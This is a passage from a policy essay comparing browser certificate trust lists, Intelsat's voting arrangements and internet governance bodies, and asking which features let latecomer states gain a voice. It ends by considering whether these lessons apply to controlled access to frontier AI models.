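An address registry has little reason to keep anyone out, because each network that joins makes the internet more useful to the others. Controls on access to frontier AI are meant to keep some people out, and two older arrangements could also refuse entry. Browser makers decide which organisations may vouch for websites. From 1964, a committee in which one American company held most of the votes decided which ground stations could use the first commercial satellite system.

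### How a browser checks a website

When you open your bank's website, your browser has to establish that it is connected to the bank. The site sends a certificate, a small file that links its domain name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority has signed the file after checking that the applicant controls the name. The browser checks that signature, then the signature of whoever vouched for the signer, and so on until it reaches an authority on a list that came with the browser or operating system. If it can't reach one, it shows a warning that scares most people away.

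Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each keep such a list and write their own criteria for admission, as Anthropic did for Project Glasswing. They have reason to be strict, because an authority on the list can normally issue a certificate for any domain. One careless issuer in the Netherlands can therefore endanger email users in Iran.

In 2005 certificate authorities and browser makers founded the CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary body that writes common rules on matters such as how an authority must check that an applicant controls a domain and how long a certificate may last. A new rule needs two-thirds of the authorities' votes and more than half of the browser makers' votes. But the forum keeps no list of trusted authorities. An authority that follows all the forum's rules still has to apply to each browser maker, which can refuse it or demand more.

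In 2019 the forum voted on cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but most issuers voted against, which was enough to block the proposal. A few months later Apple announced that its products would reject new certificates that lasted longer than 398 days, and Google and Mozilla did the same. The issuers had to comply, because hardly anyone will buy a certificate that Safari rejects.

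The browser makers' main argument for keeping the final decision is speed. If an issuer turns out to be compromised, they need to act within days and can't wait for a ballot in which the issuer and its competitors vote.

### DigiNotar, CNNIC and Kazakhstan

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one that covered Google's domains. Someone used it to spy on Gmail users, nearly all of them in Iran. Browser makers began removing DigiNotar from their lists of trusted issuers within days of learning about the false certificates at the end of August. Because the Dutch government relied on DigiNotar for its own websites, Mozilla at first exempted the government's certificates, and Microsoft delayed its update in the Netherlands at the government's request. This gave officials a little time to find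 other issuers. DigiNotar went bankrupt before the end of September.

Another removal involved CNNIC, the Chinese state agency that runs the .cn domain. In March 2015 Google found false certificates for its domains that came from MCS Holdings, an Egyptian company. CNNIC had given MCS the power to sign certificates, and MCS had put the key into a device that could read encrypted traffic. Google removed CNNIC from its list but honoured existing certificates for a time. Mozilla rejected any that CNNIC issued after 1 April. Microsoft blocked only MCS's certificate. CNNIC called Google's decision "unacceptable and unintelligible", but it had no body to appeal to.

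Kazakhstan's government was not on browsers' lists of trusted certificate authorities, so it tried to go around them. In July 2019 internet providers told customers to install a state certificate by hand, which would let officials read traffic to sites such as Facebook and Google. Browsers normally accept certificates that users add themselves, but in August Apple, Google and Mozilla blocked this one even on devices whose owners had installed it. They did the same when the government issued a new certificate in December 2020.

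These decisions probably all made users safer, but they also show that a government's status counted for little. The trust lists have owners who can quickly exclude a state's issuer, whereas nobody has the job of removing root servers. A state can leave the system, but doing so doesn't achieve much. When foreign certificate authorities stopped serving many Russian sites in 2022, Russia set up a state issuer, which Yandex's browser accepted and the leading browsers elsewhere did not.

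### The European Union makes a rule

The European Union has had its own kind of website certificate, the qualified certificate, since 2014. Issuers supervised by member states grant one after checking which company is legally behind a site. Browser makers showed little interest. In 2019 Chrome and Firefox stopped displaying company names in the address bar because users hardly noticed them. In 2021 the European Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified certificates and show the site owner's identity.

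In November 2023, as negotiators were finishing the text, several hundred security researchers signed an open letter against it. They objected that the draft would stop browser makers from setting security requirements beyond the EU's own or dropping a bad issuer without a government's agreement. Each of the 27 member states could approve an issuer whose certificates would be valid for every website in the Union. A government could use such an issuer to intercept traffic, much as Kazakhstan had tried to do. An issuer as badly run as DigiNotar might stay on browsers' trusted lists until its supervisor acted. Supporters of the rule replied that four American organisations should not decide alone which issuers Europeans can trust.

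The final law, Regulation 2024/1183, kept the obligation for browsers to recognise qualified certificates and display the identity in them, and it bars browser makers from adding mandatory requirements of their own. But its preamble leaves browser makers free to secure connections, verify domains and encrypt traffic as they think best. On this reading, Google can keep its own list for encryption and treat a qualified certificate as a separate statement about who owns the site. A browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach can also act against particular certificates at once, but must then notify the Commission and the national supervisor. If the supervisor finds no reason to withdraw the certificate's status, it asks the browser maker to lift the measure.

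The compromise addresses most of the objection, but not securely. In EU law, a preamble guides how the articles are interpreted but cannot override them, so a court may eventually have to decide how much freedom the browser makers kept.

The EU partly opened this gate by obliging browser makers to recognize certain certificates, but it did not get a vote on who joins their lists. It could impose this duty because no browser maker would give up its market of about 450 million people. Kazakhstan could give orders to its own internet providers but had no such leverage over Apple.

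### Comsat's 61 per cent

Intelsat's members had no comparable market power at the start. In 1962 the US Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (Comsat), to build a worldwide satellite system with other countries. American officials first thought Comsat could make a separate deal with each country. Pelton (2025), who worked for both Comsat and Intelsat, writes in *Comsat, Intelsat, and the Start of the Global Commercial Space Communications Industry* that the Europeans negotiated as a bloc and insisted on an international organisation. Two interim agreements founded Intelsat in August 1964, one for governments and one for the telecommunications bodies they appointed.

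Under the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966), each member paid a fixed share of the costs and had the same share of the votes. Comsat had 61 per cent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75 and the Vatican 0.05. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room. Comsat's share could therefore never fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 per cent.

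A committee of the larger shareholders, and of smaller ones that pooled their votes, made the decisions. On fourteen important matters, such as the type of satellite, the budget and the charges, the votes in favour had to exceed those of the largest member by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 points, so at the start Comsat needed at least one European ally. On some of these matters, the required margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee hadn't decided within sixty days, and Comsat then needed only those three. The other members together had only 39 per cent, so they couldn't pass anything against Comsat.

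As manager, Comsat also drafted the budgets, recommended satellites, chose most contractors and ran the system. A Comsat vice-president chaired the committee that supervised its work. No ground station could use the satellites without the committee's approval.

In an early dispute, the committee's decision benefited NASA, which wanted a satellite quickly to support its crewed missions. Reinhold Steiner, the Swiss representative, objected that this would delay a much larger satellite that many European countries, including his own, could use. After a heated discussion, the committee agreed to build NASA's satellite first.

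### A conference by a fixed date

The Europeans accepted these terms because the United States promised to renegotiate them, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Both sides expected the American technical lead to shrink, which would strengthen the Europeans' position later. The American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible.

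The committee had to report on permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969, and its report had to represent "all shades of opinion". Within three months of the report, the US government had to call an international conference. The permanent arrangements had to be open to every member of the ITU and give every party a chance to contribute to general policy. The target for bringing them into force was 1 January 1970.

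However, the interim agreements set a date for negotiation but had no expiry date. They would stay in effect until permanent ones replaced them, so a deadlock would have left Comsat with its majority and its post as manager.

The United States kept to the timetable for calling the conference, which opened on 24 February 1969. According to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper, the United States had proposed in October 1967 a governing body much like the existing committee, an assembly "generally of low key importance", and Comsat as manager "at least for the present". Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview kept by COMSAT History that there were about 69 members by the time of the talks, and that they wanted an international organisation instead of one dominated by the United States. He named Comsat's role as one of the main issues on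 which the Americans had to give way.

Reaching agreement took more than two years, three rounds of the conference and a working group that started from a compromise proposed by Japan and Australia. Of the 79 member states, 73 approved the text, none opposed it and 4 abstained, according to The American Presidency Project. It opened for signature on 20 August 1971 and needed approval from 54 of the 80 governments that were then parties. Jamaica became the fifty-fourth to approve it in December 1972 (Comsat). The new rules took effect on 12 February 1973, three years after the target.

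### Before and after

The terms of the definitive agreement are in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981).

| | Interim agreements, 1964 | Definitive agreements, in force 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest voter | Comsat, 61 per cent, never below 50.6 | No member above 40 per cent |
| Major decisions | Largest voter's share plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 on some matters after sixty days | Four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all governors but three |
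| Can the largest voter block alone? | Yes | No |
| Seats for small members | Only with 1.5 per cent of the votes, alone or pooled | Also up to five regional groups, whatever their share |
| Body with equal votes | None | Two, one for governments and one for their telecommunications bodies |
| Owner of the satellites | The members, in shares | Intelsat |
| Manager | Comsat | Comsat until 1979, then a director general |

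The 40 per cent cap alone would not have ended the American veto, because a member with 40 per cent of the votes can always prevent a two-thirds majority. The alternative route ended it by letting 21 governors on a board of 24 pass a proposal regardless of their voting shares. The United States then needed three other governors to block a proposal, whereas Comsat had previously needed none. To pass a proposal by the two-thirds route, the United States also needed at least three allies, with nearly 27 per cent of the votes between them.

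Under the interim agreements, the committee approved ground stations by weighted vote. After 1973 the board still handled individual stations, but a meeting in which every member's telecommunications body had one vote set the general rules for approving them. The meeting could act only on the board's recommendation, so large members kept some influence over the rules. The assembly of governments, which also had equal votes, mostly made recommendations.

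Comsat's loss of its management role is the clearest evidence against lock-in. In February 1973 it was the only company with experience running a commercial satellite system, which should have made it hard to replace. The new agreement gave it a contract to manage the system for six more years and required a director general to take office by the end of 1976, before that contract ended. Comsat stopped managing the system in 1979, as planned.

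The conference date set at the start opened this gate, but the Americans also had reasons to make concessions once the conference met. The system was worth little without ground stations in other countries, since a satellite call needs a station at each end. Members could leave on three months' notice, though they still had to pay what they owed. The United States also wanted developing countries to join its system rather than a Soviet one. Washington could have postponed the question for as long as Comsat's majority suited it if no date had been set, and it could have let the conference fail if it had not needed the other members.

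Latecomers to Intelsat benefited for about three decades. Membership grew from 11 countries to more than 100 by 1977 (Comsat 1978) and eventually to 170, according to Pelton. The yearly charge for a voice circuit fell from $64,000 in 1965 to $10,000 in the early 1980s. But telephone monopolies owned most of Intelsat and often kept the savings instead of passing them on to callers.

Rival satellites and fibre-optic cables then took the profitable routes. Intelsat had to charge the same rates everywhere, so when competition forced its prices down in rich countries, they fell in poor ones too. According to Forethought, this is largely why rich members stopped supporting it. Private investors took over in 2001, the company later went bankrupt, and its Luxembourg rival SES bought it in July 2025.

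The member states kept a small organisation, ITSO, to protect what they still held in common, mainly rights to radio frequencies at particular positions in orbit. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (June 2026) listed recent losses. The latest was the position at 177 degrees east. The government responsible for its registration asked to cancel that registration four days before a treaty amendment meant to protect such positions took effect.

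### Intelsat as a model for advanced AI

Forethought, a research organisation, proposes early Intelsat as a model for an international project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant mental work. The usual models are the Manhattan Project and CERN, the European physics laboratory. Forethought thinks Intelsat fits better in one respect, because AGI would be mainly a commercial technology, as satellites were.

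The paper's argument starts from American interests, on the view that no project is likely to succeed against them. The United States could have built a satellite system alone but chose not to, because it wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union and coverage of the developing world. Weighted votes let it keep control while giving its allies some influence. The interim agreements took only two years to negotiate after Congress passed the 1962 act, partly because few countries took part and they left the hardest questions for later. The project also influenced the technology. AT&T had planned satellites in medium orbits, which would have served mainly rich countries. Intelsat used high orbits, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator and simpler ground stations can reach it.

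Forethought discusses four differences between satellites and AGI:

- AGI could be worth far more, which might make allies more willing to accept unequal terms.
- It would matter more to armies, so the United States might be less willing to share it.
- Governments built much of the early satellite technology, whereas private companies lead in AI.
- The United States depends more on its allies, especially for chips from Taiwan and the Dutch machines that make them. This gives allies more to bargain with but could slow an agreement.

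Forethought concludes that none of these undermines the model, and suggests limiting membership, perhaps to the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States).

The military difference seems the most serious. Intelsat shared inventions and technical data from its contracts with all its members, while armed forces ran their own secret satellites. An AI model that finds flaws in power-grid software is useful to both civilians and armed forces, so the two uses would be hard to separate in the same way. A project of five close allies might avoid the problem, but it would leave out most of the countries that gained from Intelsat's renegotiation. Intelsat's members also got their better terms while they were supplying ground stations that the system needed, and few countries supply anything as necessary to frontier AI.

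Forethought also doesn't argue that an international AGI project is desirable, only that Intelsat is a good design if there is to be one. The philosopher William MacAskill went further in a January 2026 note. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* contains his draft treaty, which draws heavily on Intelsat and is meant to avoid fixing major decisions permanently. He wants the project to have a monopoly on developing AGI and to prevent the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. In a forum post, *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, MacAskill (2026) described the note as closer to work in progress than Forethought's usual publications and said he did not currently plan to take the research further.

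## Which features let latecomer states gain a voice?

Jon Postel assigned country domains and root servers in the same years and just as informally. Kenya's government and internet providers chose the country's current registry, but no African government has a say over who runs a root server. To find out why latecomer states gained a voice in some arrangements and not others, we can compare seven arrangements on seven features that might have mattered.

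Some latecomers gained control over part of the resource, while others got a vote on how everybody uses it, a right to give advice, or only the service. Malcolm (2015), in *Criteria of meaningful stakeholder inclusion in internet governance*, argued that the label "multi-stakeholder" is too crude for judging internet governance bodies, because some that use it are not very open. The table therefore grades the outcomes. "Partly" means that a feature was weak or applied only to some states.

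| Gate | What latecomers got | Exit or rival | Gatekeeper needs them | Divides by territory | Fixed date | Published entry criteria | Someone can hand over power | Outside shock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country domains | Control | No | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Address registries | Control, by the region's providers | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Intelsat | A vote | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
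| ICANN's authoriser | One vote in five, shared by all governments | Partly | Partly | No | Missed | No | Yes | Yes |
| ICANN's government committee | Advice | Partly | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Browser trust lists | Service only; for the EU, also a binding rule | Partly | EU only | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Root servers | Service only | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |

Four of the seven gates opened, if we count a gate as open when latecomers got control or a vote. ICANN's authoriser barely qualifies, because governments share a single vote there and sometimes lose it.

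### Resources that divide by territory

Latecomers gained control only at the two gates where the resource divides by territory. When a territory's share changes hands, nobody outside it loses, so few people have reason to object. Governments on ICANN's government committee also had their greatest success over .africa, a name that belonged to a region.

The drawback is that a state that controls its own share gets no say over the rest. Africa's registry, for example, could not reclaim the address blocks given out before it existed.

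Whether a resource is divided also depends partly on how it was designed. Taylor points out that if several powerful governments had taken part from the beginning, domain names might have ended up in separate national systems, as telephone numbers did. The root is a single list because its designers wanted one for everybody.

Intelsat shows that latecomers can gain a voice even when the resource cannot be divided. Its satellites could not be split among the members, so the members got votes on how to run them.

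### What the gatekeeper needs

The United States gave way at Intelsat partly because it needed the other members' ground stations. Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* found a similar pattern across communications. States created common rules for the radio spectrum, where no state could settle the conflicts alone. They created none for international radio broadcasting or for observing the earth from satellites, where power was lopsided and states disagreed about basic principles.

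The EU is a useful test because it had a large market in both of its disputes. In 2005 it proposed to internationalise internet governance and limit ICANN's power to make policy. The proposal failed, and Mayer-Schönberger and Ziewitz's *Jefferson Rebuffed* regards this as a missed opportunity. In 2024 the EU succeeded in requiring browser makers to recognise its certificates. Browser makers need their European users. In 2005, by contrast, the United States could keep the DNS root running without European approval, and Europeans depended on it. The later demand was also smaller, since the EU imposed a duty on browser makers and did not ask for a role in governance.

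The history of the internet address registries suggests that latecomers can gain a voice even when incumbents don't need their cooperation. The three existing registries could have kept serving Africa and Latin America, but they gave up the work because networks there wanted their own registries, and they seem to have lost little by doing so.

### Exit and rivals

A latecomer's bargaining position also depends on whether it can do without the gatekeeper. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* compares international institutions to firms. An institution must adjust or lose members when they have good alternatives, but without that competition it can stay rigid for a long time, even if many members are unhappy.

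In the early 1980s Japan demanded more votes and more staff posts at both the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and got what it wanted much faster at the Bank. Japan was equally rich in both negotiations, so its wealth cannot explain the difference. Many governments and private donors can pay for development, but Lipscy thinks there are strong reasons to have a single institution manage financial crises.

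Intelsat fits this account. In a study of the organisation, Marcellus Snow writes that rival satellite systems had become commercially feasible by the time of the renegotiation. Canada and Indonesia had their own projects, and European and Arab states were considering regional ones. A clause restricting such systems was by far the most controversial issue in the talks.

States tend to gain more influence from being able to leave an organisation than from leaving it. Brazil quit the League of Nations in 1926 because it could not get a permanent seat on the Council, and never returned. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, in 1984, partly to speed up reform, but according to Lipscy serious reform came only in 1999. Both organisations could carry on without the member that left. A threat to leave probably works best when the gatekeeper needs the member, as it did at Intelsat.

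Being able to partly bypass a closed group can reduce the pressure on it to admit new members. In the internet's domain name system, for example, resolvers can keep their own copy of the root zone and networks can host a copy of a root server, so few of them have a practical reason to demand a place among the root server operators.

Rivals may also take in those whom a scheme excludes, leaving the original scheme unchanged. Auld's *How Private Programs Have Developed to Certify Social and Environmental Standards* compares schemes that label coffee, fish and timber as responsibly produced. Fair trade coffee started in the Netherlands in the late 1980s and admitted only small cooperatives. Its early members had little reason to let in plantations, because a label is worth more when competitors lack it. Another scheme, Utz Certified, then formed to cover plantations as well, and Fair Trade USA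 later left the international fair trade organisation so that it could certify them. Plantations thus got a label without getting a say in the original scheme. Auld counted five programmes in coffee and six in fisheries but only two in forestry, where the Forest Stewardship Council had taken an inclusive approach to membership.

The root has never lost users in this way. *The Origins and Growth of Social and Environmental Certification Programs* (Auld 2007) distinguishes coordination problems, where everyone gains from using the same standard, from cooperation problems, where following the rules is burdensome and people are tempted to leave or cheat. A dominant standard keeps its users when the problem is one of coordination. A country that sets up its own root risks losing contact with everyone else, whereas coffee growers who give up a label lose the buyers who look for it. Unhappy governments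 therefore stayed with the root and argued, while unhappy coffee organisations left.

### Dates

The United States kept its date for calling the Intelsat conference but missed its date for ending its oversight of ICANN by sixteen years.

Intelsat's date triggered a meeting with an agenda for all its members, whereas ICANN's only ended an agreement, which the Commerce Department could extend without asking anyone abroad.

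An agreed procedure probably mattered as much as the date. Raymond and DeNardis (2015), in *Multistakeholderism*, argue that negotiations tend to fail when the parties have not first agreed how to make rules. They find five competing views of proper procedure in internet governance, held by rich democracies, by China and Russia, by developing countries, by engineers and by companies. Intelsat's founders had settled who would attend the conference while they were still few. At the 2005 Tunis summit, governments were still arguing about whether states alone should decide.

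Country domains and address registries opened without a set date, so a set date is not necessary. Intelsat is the only case in which the gatekeeper kept to one, and its members had other advantages, so we cannot say that they gained their votes because of the date.

### Outside shocks

Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 made American oversight of the internet's root harder to defend, and within a year the United States announced that it would give up that role. *Theory before Policy* (2015), a book chapter on the governance of communications, describes an earlier disruption of this kind. When the United States broke up the telephone company AT&T and embraced the internet, companies and experts in other countries began to doubt that their own arrangements could last, and pushed for change at home. The outcome still depended on how governments bargained and which alternatives were available.

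Elsewhere, shocks did little for latecomers or worked against them. After the DigiNotar break-in of 2011, browser makers removed the company from their lists of trusted certificate issuers within days, which gave them a better argument for deciding alone. The American announcement of 2014 prompted the root server operators to start writing rules, but twelve years later the same twelve organisations still ran the servers. The three gates that opened furthest had no comparable shock.

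### Published entry criteria

Networks in Latin America could read the 2001 criteria for new address registries and then show that their proposed registry met them. Published criteria help latecomers because an application no longer depends on knowing the right person, and a refusal needs a reason that others can check.

Browser makers also publish criteria, but these did not protect China's CNNIC when Google removed it, because Google both wrote the rules and judged the case. Criteria helped most where someone other than the existing members applied them, as ICANN did with the registries.

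Admission also does not guarantee influence. Anyone may join the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's core standards, and take part in its debates, but Raymond and DeNardis note that in practice newcomers need technical knowledge, English, money for travel and familiarity with the group's habits. Companies can join the ITU, but they still classify it as a hierarchy because only states can change its treaties. Rein and Frank write in *The Legal Commitment of the United States to the INTELSAT System* that the 1962 satellite act authorised a system to serve all nations without discrimination. But two years later the United States negotiated an agreement that gave Comsat most of the votes.

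Sometimes the criteria give a voice to a region's private companies rather than its governments. The Internet Governance Project's *The Power to Govern Ourselves* (2024) recalls that the founders of ICANN and the address registries often spoke of "privatization" and never used the word "multistakeholder". They wrote rules for private members, so Africa gained a registry that its internet providers control, and governments had to seek influence informally, for example by endorsing board candidates.

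### An authoriser able to hand over its power

Nobody has the job of changing the list of root server operators, so latecomer states have nobody to persuade. Even an operator that wanted to admit Kenya could only give up its own place. In the other six cases, somebody could change who decides. The Commerce Department could let its contract with ICANN expire, Intelsat's members could sign a new treaty, and ICANN's board could transfer a country's domain.

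This feature looks close to necessary for latecomer states to gain a voice, but arrangements that exclude them can have it too. Each browser maker, for example, could hand its trust list to an outside body at any time, but none has wanted to.

### Which combinations worked

No single feature appears in every arrangement that gave latecomer states a voice and in none of those that didn't. Two combinations of features distinguish the two groups better, one for control and one for votes.

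Latecomers gained control when the resource was divided by territory, somebody had the power to reassign it, and the rules gave weight to what people in the territory wanted. The history of country domains suggests that all three mattered. Postel could reassign .ke, which already concerned only Kenya, but he normally needed the old manager's consent. Kenya's new registry got the domain after ICANN gave governments' wishes more weight, though by then ICANN was also under pressure to sign agreements with country managers.

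Where the resource could not be divided, latecomers got votes when the gatekeeper needed them and some event forced a decision. Intelsat needed them badly, and the date of its conference was fixed. The United States, which authorised ICANN, needed other governments less, since it mainly wanted them to stop asking for a UN takeover. A scandal forced the decision, and the United States chose the terms. Other governments gained much less than Intelsat's members did.

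The EU's dealings with browser makers suggest that a strong need may not give latecomer states a share of control if nothing forces the incumbents to discuss it. EU lawmakers could impose a duty from outside, but the browser makers never had to discuss who should control the trust lists. ICANN's government committee is in a similar position. The board cannot ignore governments, but it has never had to offer them seats.

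### Could a state's power explain the pattern?

Among states facing the same gate, strength partly explains which ones get a voice, so the gate's features are not the whole explanation. The EU got a rule from browser makers, while Kazakhstan got nothing. In the .xxx dispute, ICANN's board delayed its vote after the United States objected, although Sweden and Brazil had objected earlier.

A state's power is a much poorer guide to which arrangements gave latecomers a voice. Kenya got control of its national internet domain, while the EU failed in 2005 to change who oversaw the root of the domain name system. Lipscy gives a similar example from the United Nations. In 2010 Japan and Germany together paid about 20 per cent of the UN's regular budget, while China paid 3.2 per cent and Russia 1.6 per cent. Yet Japan and Germany have no permanent seats on the Security Council, while China and Russia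 have them because they were among the victors of 1945.

Evidence on product standards also counts against an explanation based on power alone. Büthe and Mattli (2010), in *Standards for global markets*, studied ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, two private bodies that write about 80 per cent of international product standards. Engineers draft each standard in committees, and in the last stages every country has one vote. Büthe and Mattli surveyed standards managers in five industries in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and Britain, and received 1,385 replies. Of the European firms, 93 per cent agreed that standards should be set first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of American firms.

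American firms reported more often than European ones that the first draft of an international standard differed from their existing practice. The United States and Europe were about equally powerful, so power alone does not predict this gap. Büthe and Mattli attribute it to how each side organises standard-setting at home. A European country usually has one national standards body, which tells firms early about new proposals and settles a common position. The United States has several hundred competing bodies, which treat information as something to sell and have no way to agree on a common position. Firms on both sides rated early involvement as the most important reason for success. The rules also put latecomers at a disadvantage, because a committee does not normally reopen a question it has settled.

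These are firms' own judgements from 2001 and 2002, and they concern screws and medical devices more than access to a scarce resource. Still, they suggest adding an eighth feature to the table, whether latecomers arrive early and speak together. The Europeans bargained as a bloc at Intelsat, and the African Union gave its members one position on .africa. Speaking together was not enough for the EU in 2005. It may affect how well latecomers use an opening more than whether they get one.

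The seven cases cannot rule out a stronger version of the power argument, which concerns the power of the country where the gate is. The United States agreed to Intelsat's new terms, chose the conditions for ICANN's independence, and until 2016 approved every transfer of a country domain. None of these gates opened against its wishes. American consent may therefore be a condition for all of them, but it varies too little across the cases to test this. Browser makers act without the US government's approval, but they are American too, and none has yet given a foreign state a seat.

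### Seven cases are few

Seven features that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and seven cases can cover at most seven of those combinations. Some column in the table is therefore likely to fit well by luck. If coin tosses had filled in every cell, the chance that a given column would match the split between open and closed gates in at least six of the seven cases, in one direction or the other, would be 16 in 128, or one in eight. The chance that at least one of the seven columns would do so is 1 − (7/8)⁷, or about 61 per cent.

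The table contains such a fit. If we count "partly" and "missed" as absent, the absence of an outside shock matches the split best, failing only for ICANN's authoriser. Few people would conclude from this that latecomers do better in quiet times. The perfect match between territory and control is less likely to be luck, but a table filled in by coin tosses would still contain a perfect match about one time in ten. Territory is credible more because of the mechanism than because of the count.

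The cases are not independent either. Five of the seven grew out of the work of Postel and his colleagues, and ICANN was later involved in all five. In 1999 it gave governments more say over country domains in response to the same critics who wanted a stronger government committee. For some purposes we have only three cases: the internet's names and numbers, the browsers and Intelsat.

We chose all seven cases knowing their outcomes, which affects some columns more than others. An engineer in 1964 could have said that satellites need ground stations abroad, and anyone can count the EU's consumers. But we infer that ICANN needed governments' goodwill largely from the concessions it made, so that need cannot explain the concessions. Our selection also leaves out gates that collapsed or that rivals replaced. Auld's coffee schemes suggest that a closed gate can end this way, and an account based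 on survivors will overstate how often latecomers have to choose between seeking a voice and getting nothing.

Finally, most of these gatekeepers benefited when more people used what they controlled. Only the browser makers protect their users mainly by keeping applicants out, and they have not given any government a vote.

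## Does the internet's history carry over to frontier AI?

Browser makers are the closest match to AI companies among the seven gatekeepers, because both turn applicants away to protect other people. How far the comparison holds depends first on the effect of admitting one more user.

### What one more user adds

A Kenyan bank that joins the domain name system benefits everyone else on it, because they can now reach the bank, but if Anthropic admits the same bank to Project Glasswing, the other partners also take on a risk, since an attacker might get access to the model through the bank. If each partner independently had a one in a thousand chance of leaking access in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be 5 per cent with 50 partners (roughly the number Anthropic started with), 18 per cent with 200, and 63 per cent with 1,000. With the hundreds of thousands of organisations that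 Anthropic thinks will need such tools, a leak would be practically certain.

In Arthur's model, each new adopter can make a technology less valuable to the others, and a market where this happens doesn't lock in. But defenders also help each other. A partner who fixes a flaw in Linux protects everyone who runs it, so the first admissions may improve safety more than they reduce it. An access programme can also have increasing returns when the model it controls has none. If insurers began to accept a place in one programme as proof of good security, each insurer that did so would make the place more valuable. Any lock-in will probably come from the vetting rather than the models.

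Rival AI models are also much easier to use than rival domain name systems were. People who tried AlterNIC's names in 1996 could not share them with most of the internet, but a team that changes its AI model can still work with everyone else. Anthropic expected competitors to match Mythos within a year.

Usage figures suggest that leaving a closed model is harder in practice. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) cites MIT and Georgia Tech research in which closed models had about 80 per cent of usage and 96 per cent of revenue, although open models often cost less and increasingly perform as well. It attributes this to switching costs. When OpenAI changed how programs connect to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced expensive migrations. Buyers may also simply prefer the best model, which would produce the same figures without lock-in.

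### Who owns the base, and who can check it

*Nobody's Blueprint* (Kim, 2026) traces another difference between the internet and frontier AI to who funded them. American agencies funded the internet's early development and shaped its protocols, so the state kept some control after companies moved in. Private firms built frontier AI with private money, and industry produced nearly 90 per cent of the notable models released in 2024.

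The Commerce Department could end its role in managing the internet's root zone by letting a contract expire. It owns no frontier model, so although it can ban Anthropic from serving a foreign hospital, or lift that ban, it can't give a foreign government a share in running Mythos.

Kim's contrast is slightly too simple for names and numbers, because Postel, a contractor, made many of the choices himself. The computer scientist Konwinski similarly argues in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* that the openness of the internet as a whole was not inevitable and came from decisions by people such as Vint Cerf, who helped develop the protocols, and Tim Berners-Lee, who designed the web. Even with open protocols, the list of root server operators has stayed closed.

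Outsiders can also easily check the root by its signature. They have no such check on a claim that a model is too dangerous to release, because the NSA's test is classified and the companies hold most of the other evidence. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith", and the objection applies equally to claims about danger. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that independent auditors can check.

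Secrecy also makes it harder to test whether an arrangement has outlasted its reason, because outsiders can't show that the danger has passed if only the gatekeeper knows whether it has.

### Should AI copy the internet?

Charles Mok, the former ICANN volunteer leader, thinks the internet's history does not carry over to frontier AI. In CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?*, he recalls that the internet's founders wanted "one world, one Internet" and asks whether any sane person wants one AI for the whole world. Most governments want more suppliers. They associate "internet sovereignty" with the threat of shutdowns, and "AI sovereignty" with protecting their own languages and autonomy. Mok attributes ICANN to unusually good luck. The academic network was just becoming commercial, the US government wanted to hand over its administration, and a group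 of engineers was ready to argue about how to run it. ICANN could also fund itself from domain name fees, which still pay for open participation, whereas a body for AI would need another source of money.

Sophia Bekele, who lost the .africa dispute, read Mok as recommending ICANN as a model for AI governance, which he denied. She then quoted a 2024 post in which he had called ICANN a "potential model", and accepted that his view might have changed (CircleID). By the end, neither wanted to copy ICANN, but they wanted different things from a new body. Mok wants bottom-up decision-making like ICANN's, which he thinks AI governance lacks entirely. Bekele thinks participation is worth little if a party can win its case and still get nothing. She wants a forum that can examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and she wants developing countries to co-write the rules.

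Bekele cites the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 as evidence of demand for such a forum. It had 88 signatories, including the United States and China. She also reports that the American delegation at the same summit rejected "global governance of AI", so a powerful state is evidently much more willing to sign principles than to share control.

Mueller, the historian of ICANN, draws the most favourable lesson. According to Georgia Tech's summary, he advises against assuming that state control is the best answer to fears about AI, since states often turn technologies into weapons or use them for surveillance. He suggests looking at multistakeholder bodies, industry self-regulation or new transnational arrangements. The risk he describes is real, and ICANN did resist political pressure when it refused to remove Russian domains. But a private AI gatekeeper can't be neutral in the same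 way, because giving Russian organisations access to Mythos could make people less safe, whereas keeping Russian domains online did not. ICANN also had the backing of the US government for eighteen years, and that government ruled out control by other states.

Kim uses genetically modified crops as the precedent instead. In the 1990s governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to demonstrate safety, without trying to match the biotechnology companies. That approach suits a country that wants to keep a dangerous product out. A latecomer state seeking access to frontier AI has the opposite problem, because it wants a product that someone else is withholding, and controlling its own border doesn't help. Kim also published on 3 April, four days before Glasswing opened. The absence of government she described had ended in Washington by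 June, but her description still fits most other capitals fairly well.

### The case that the gates will harden

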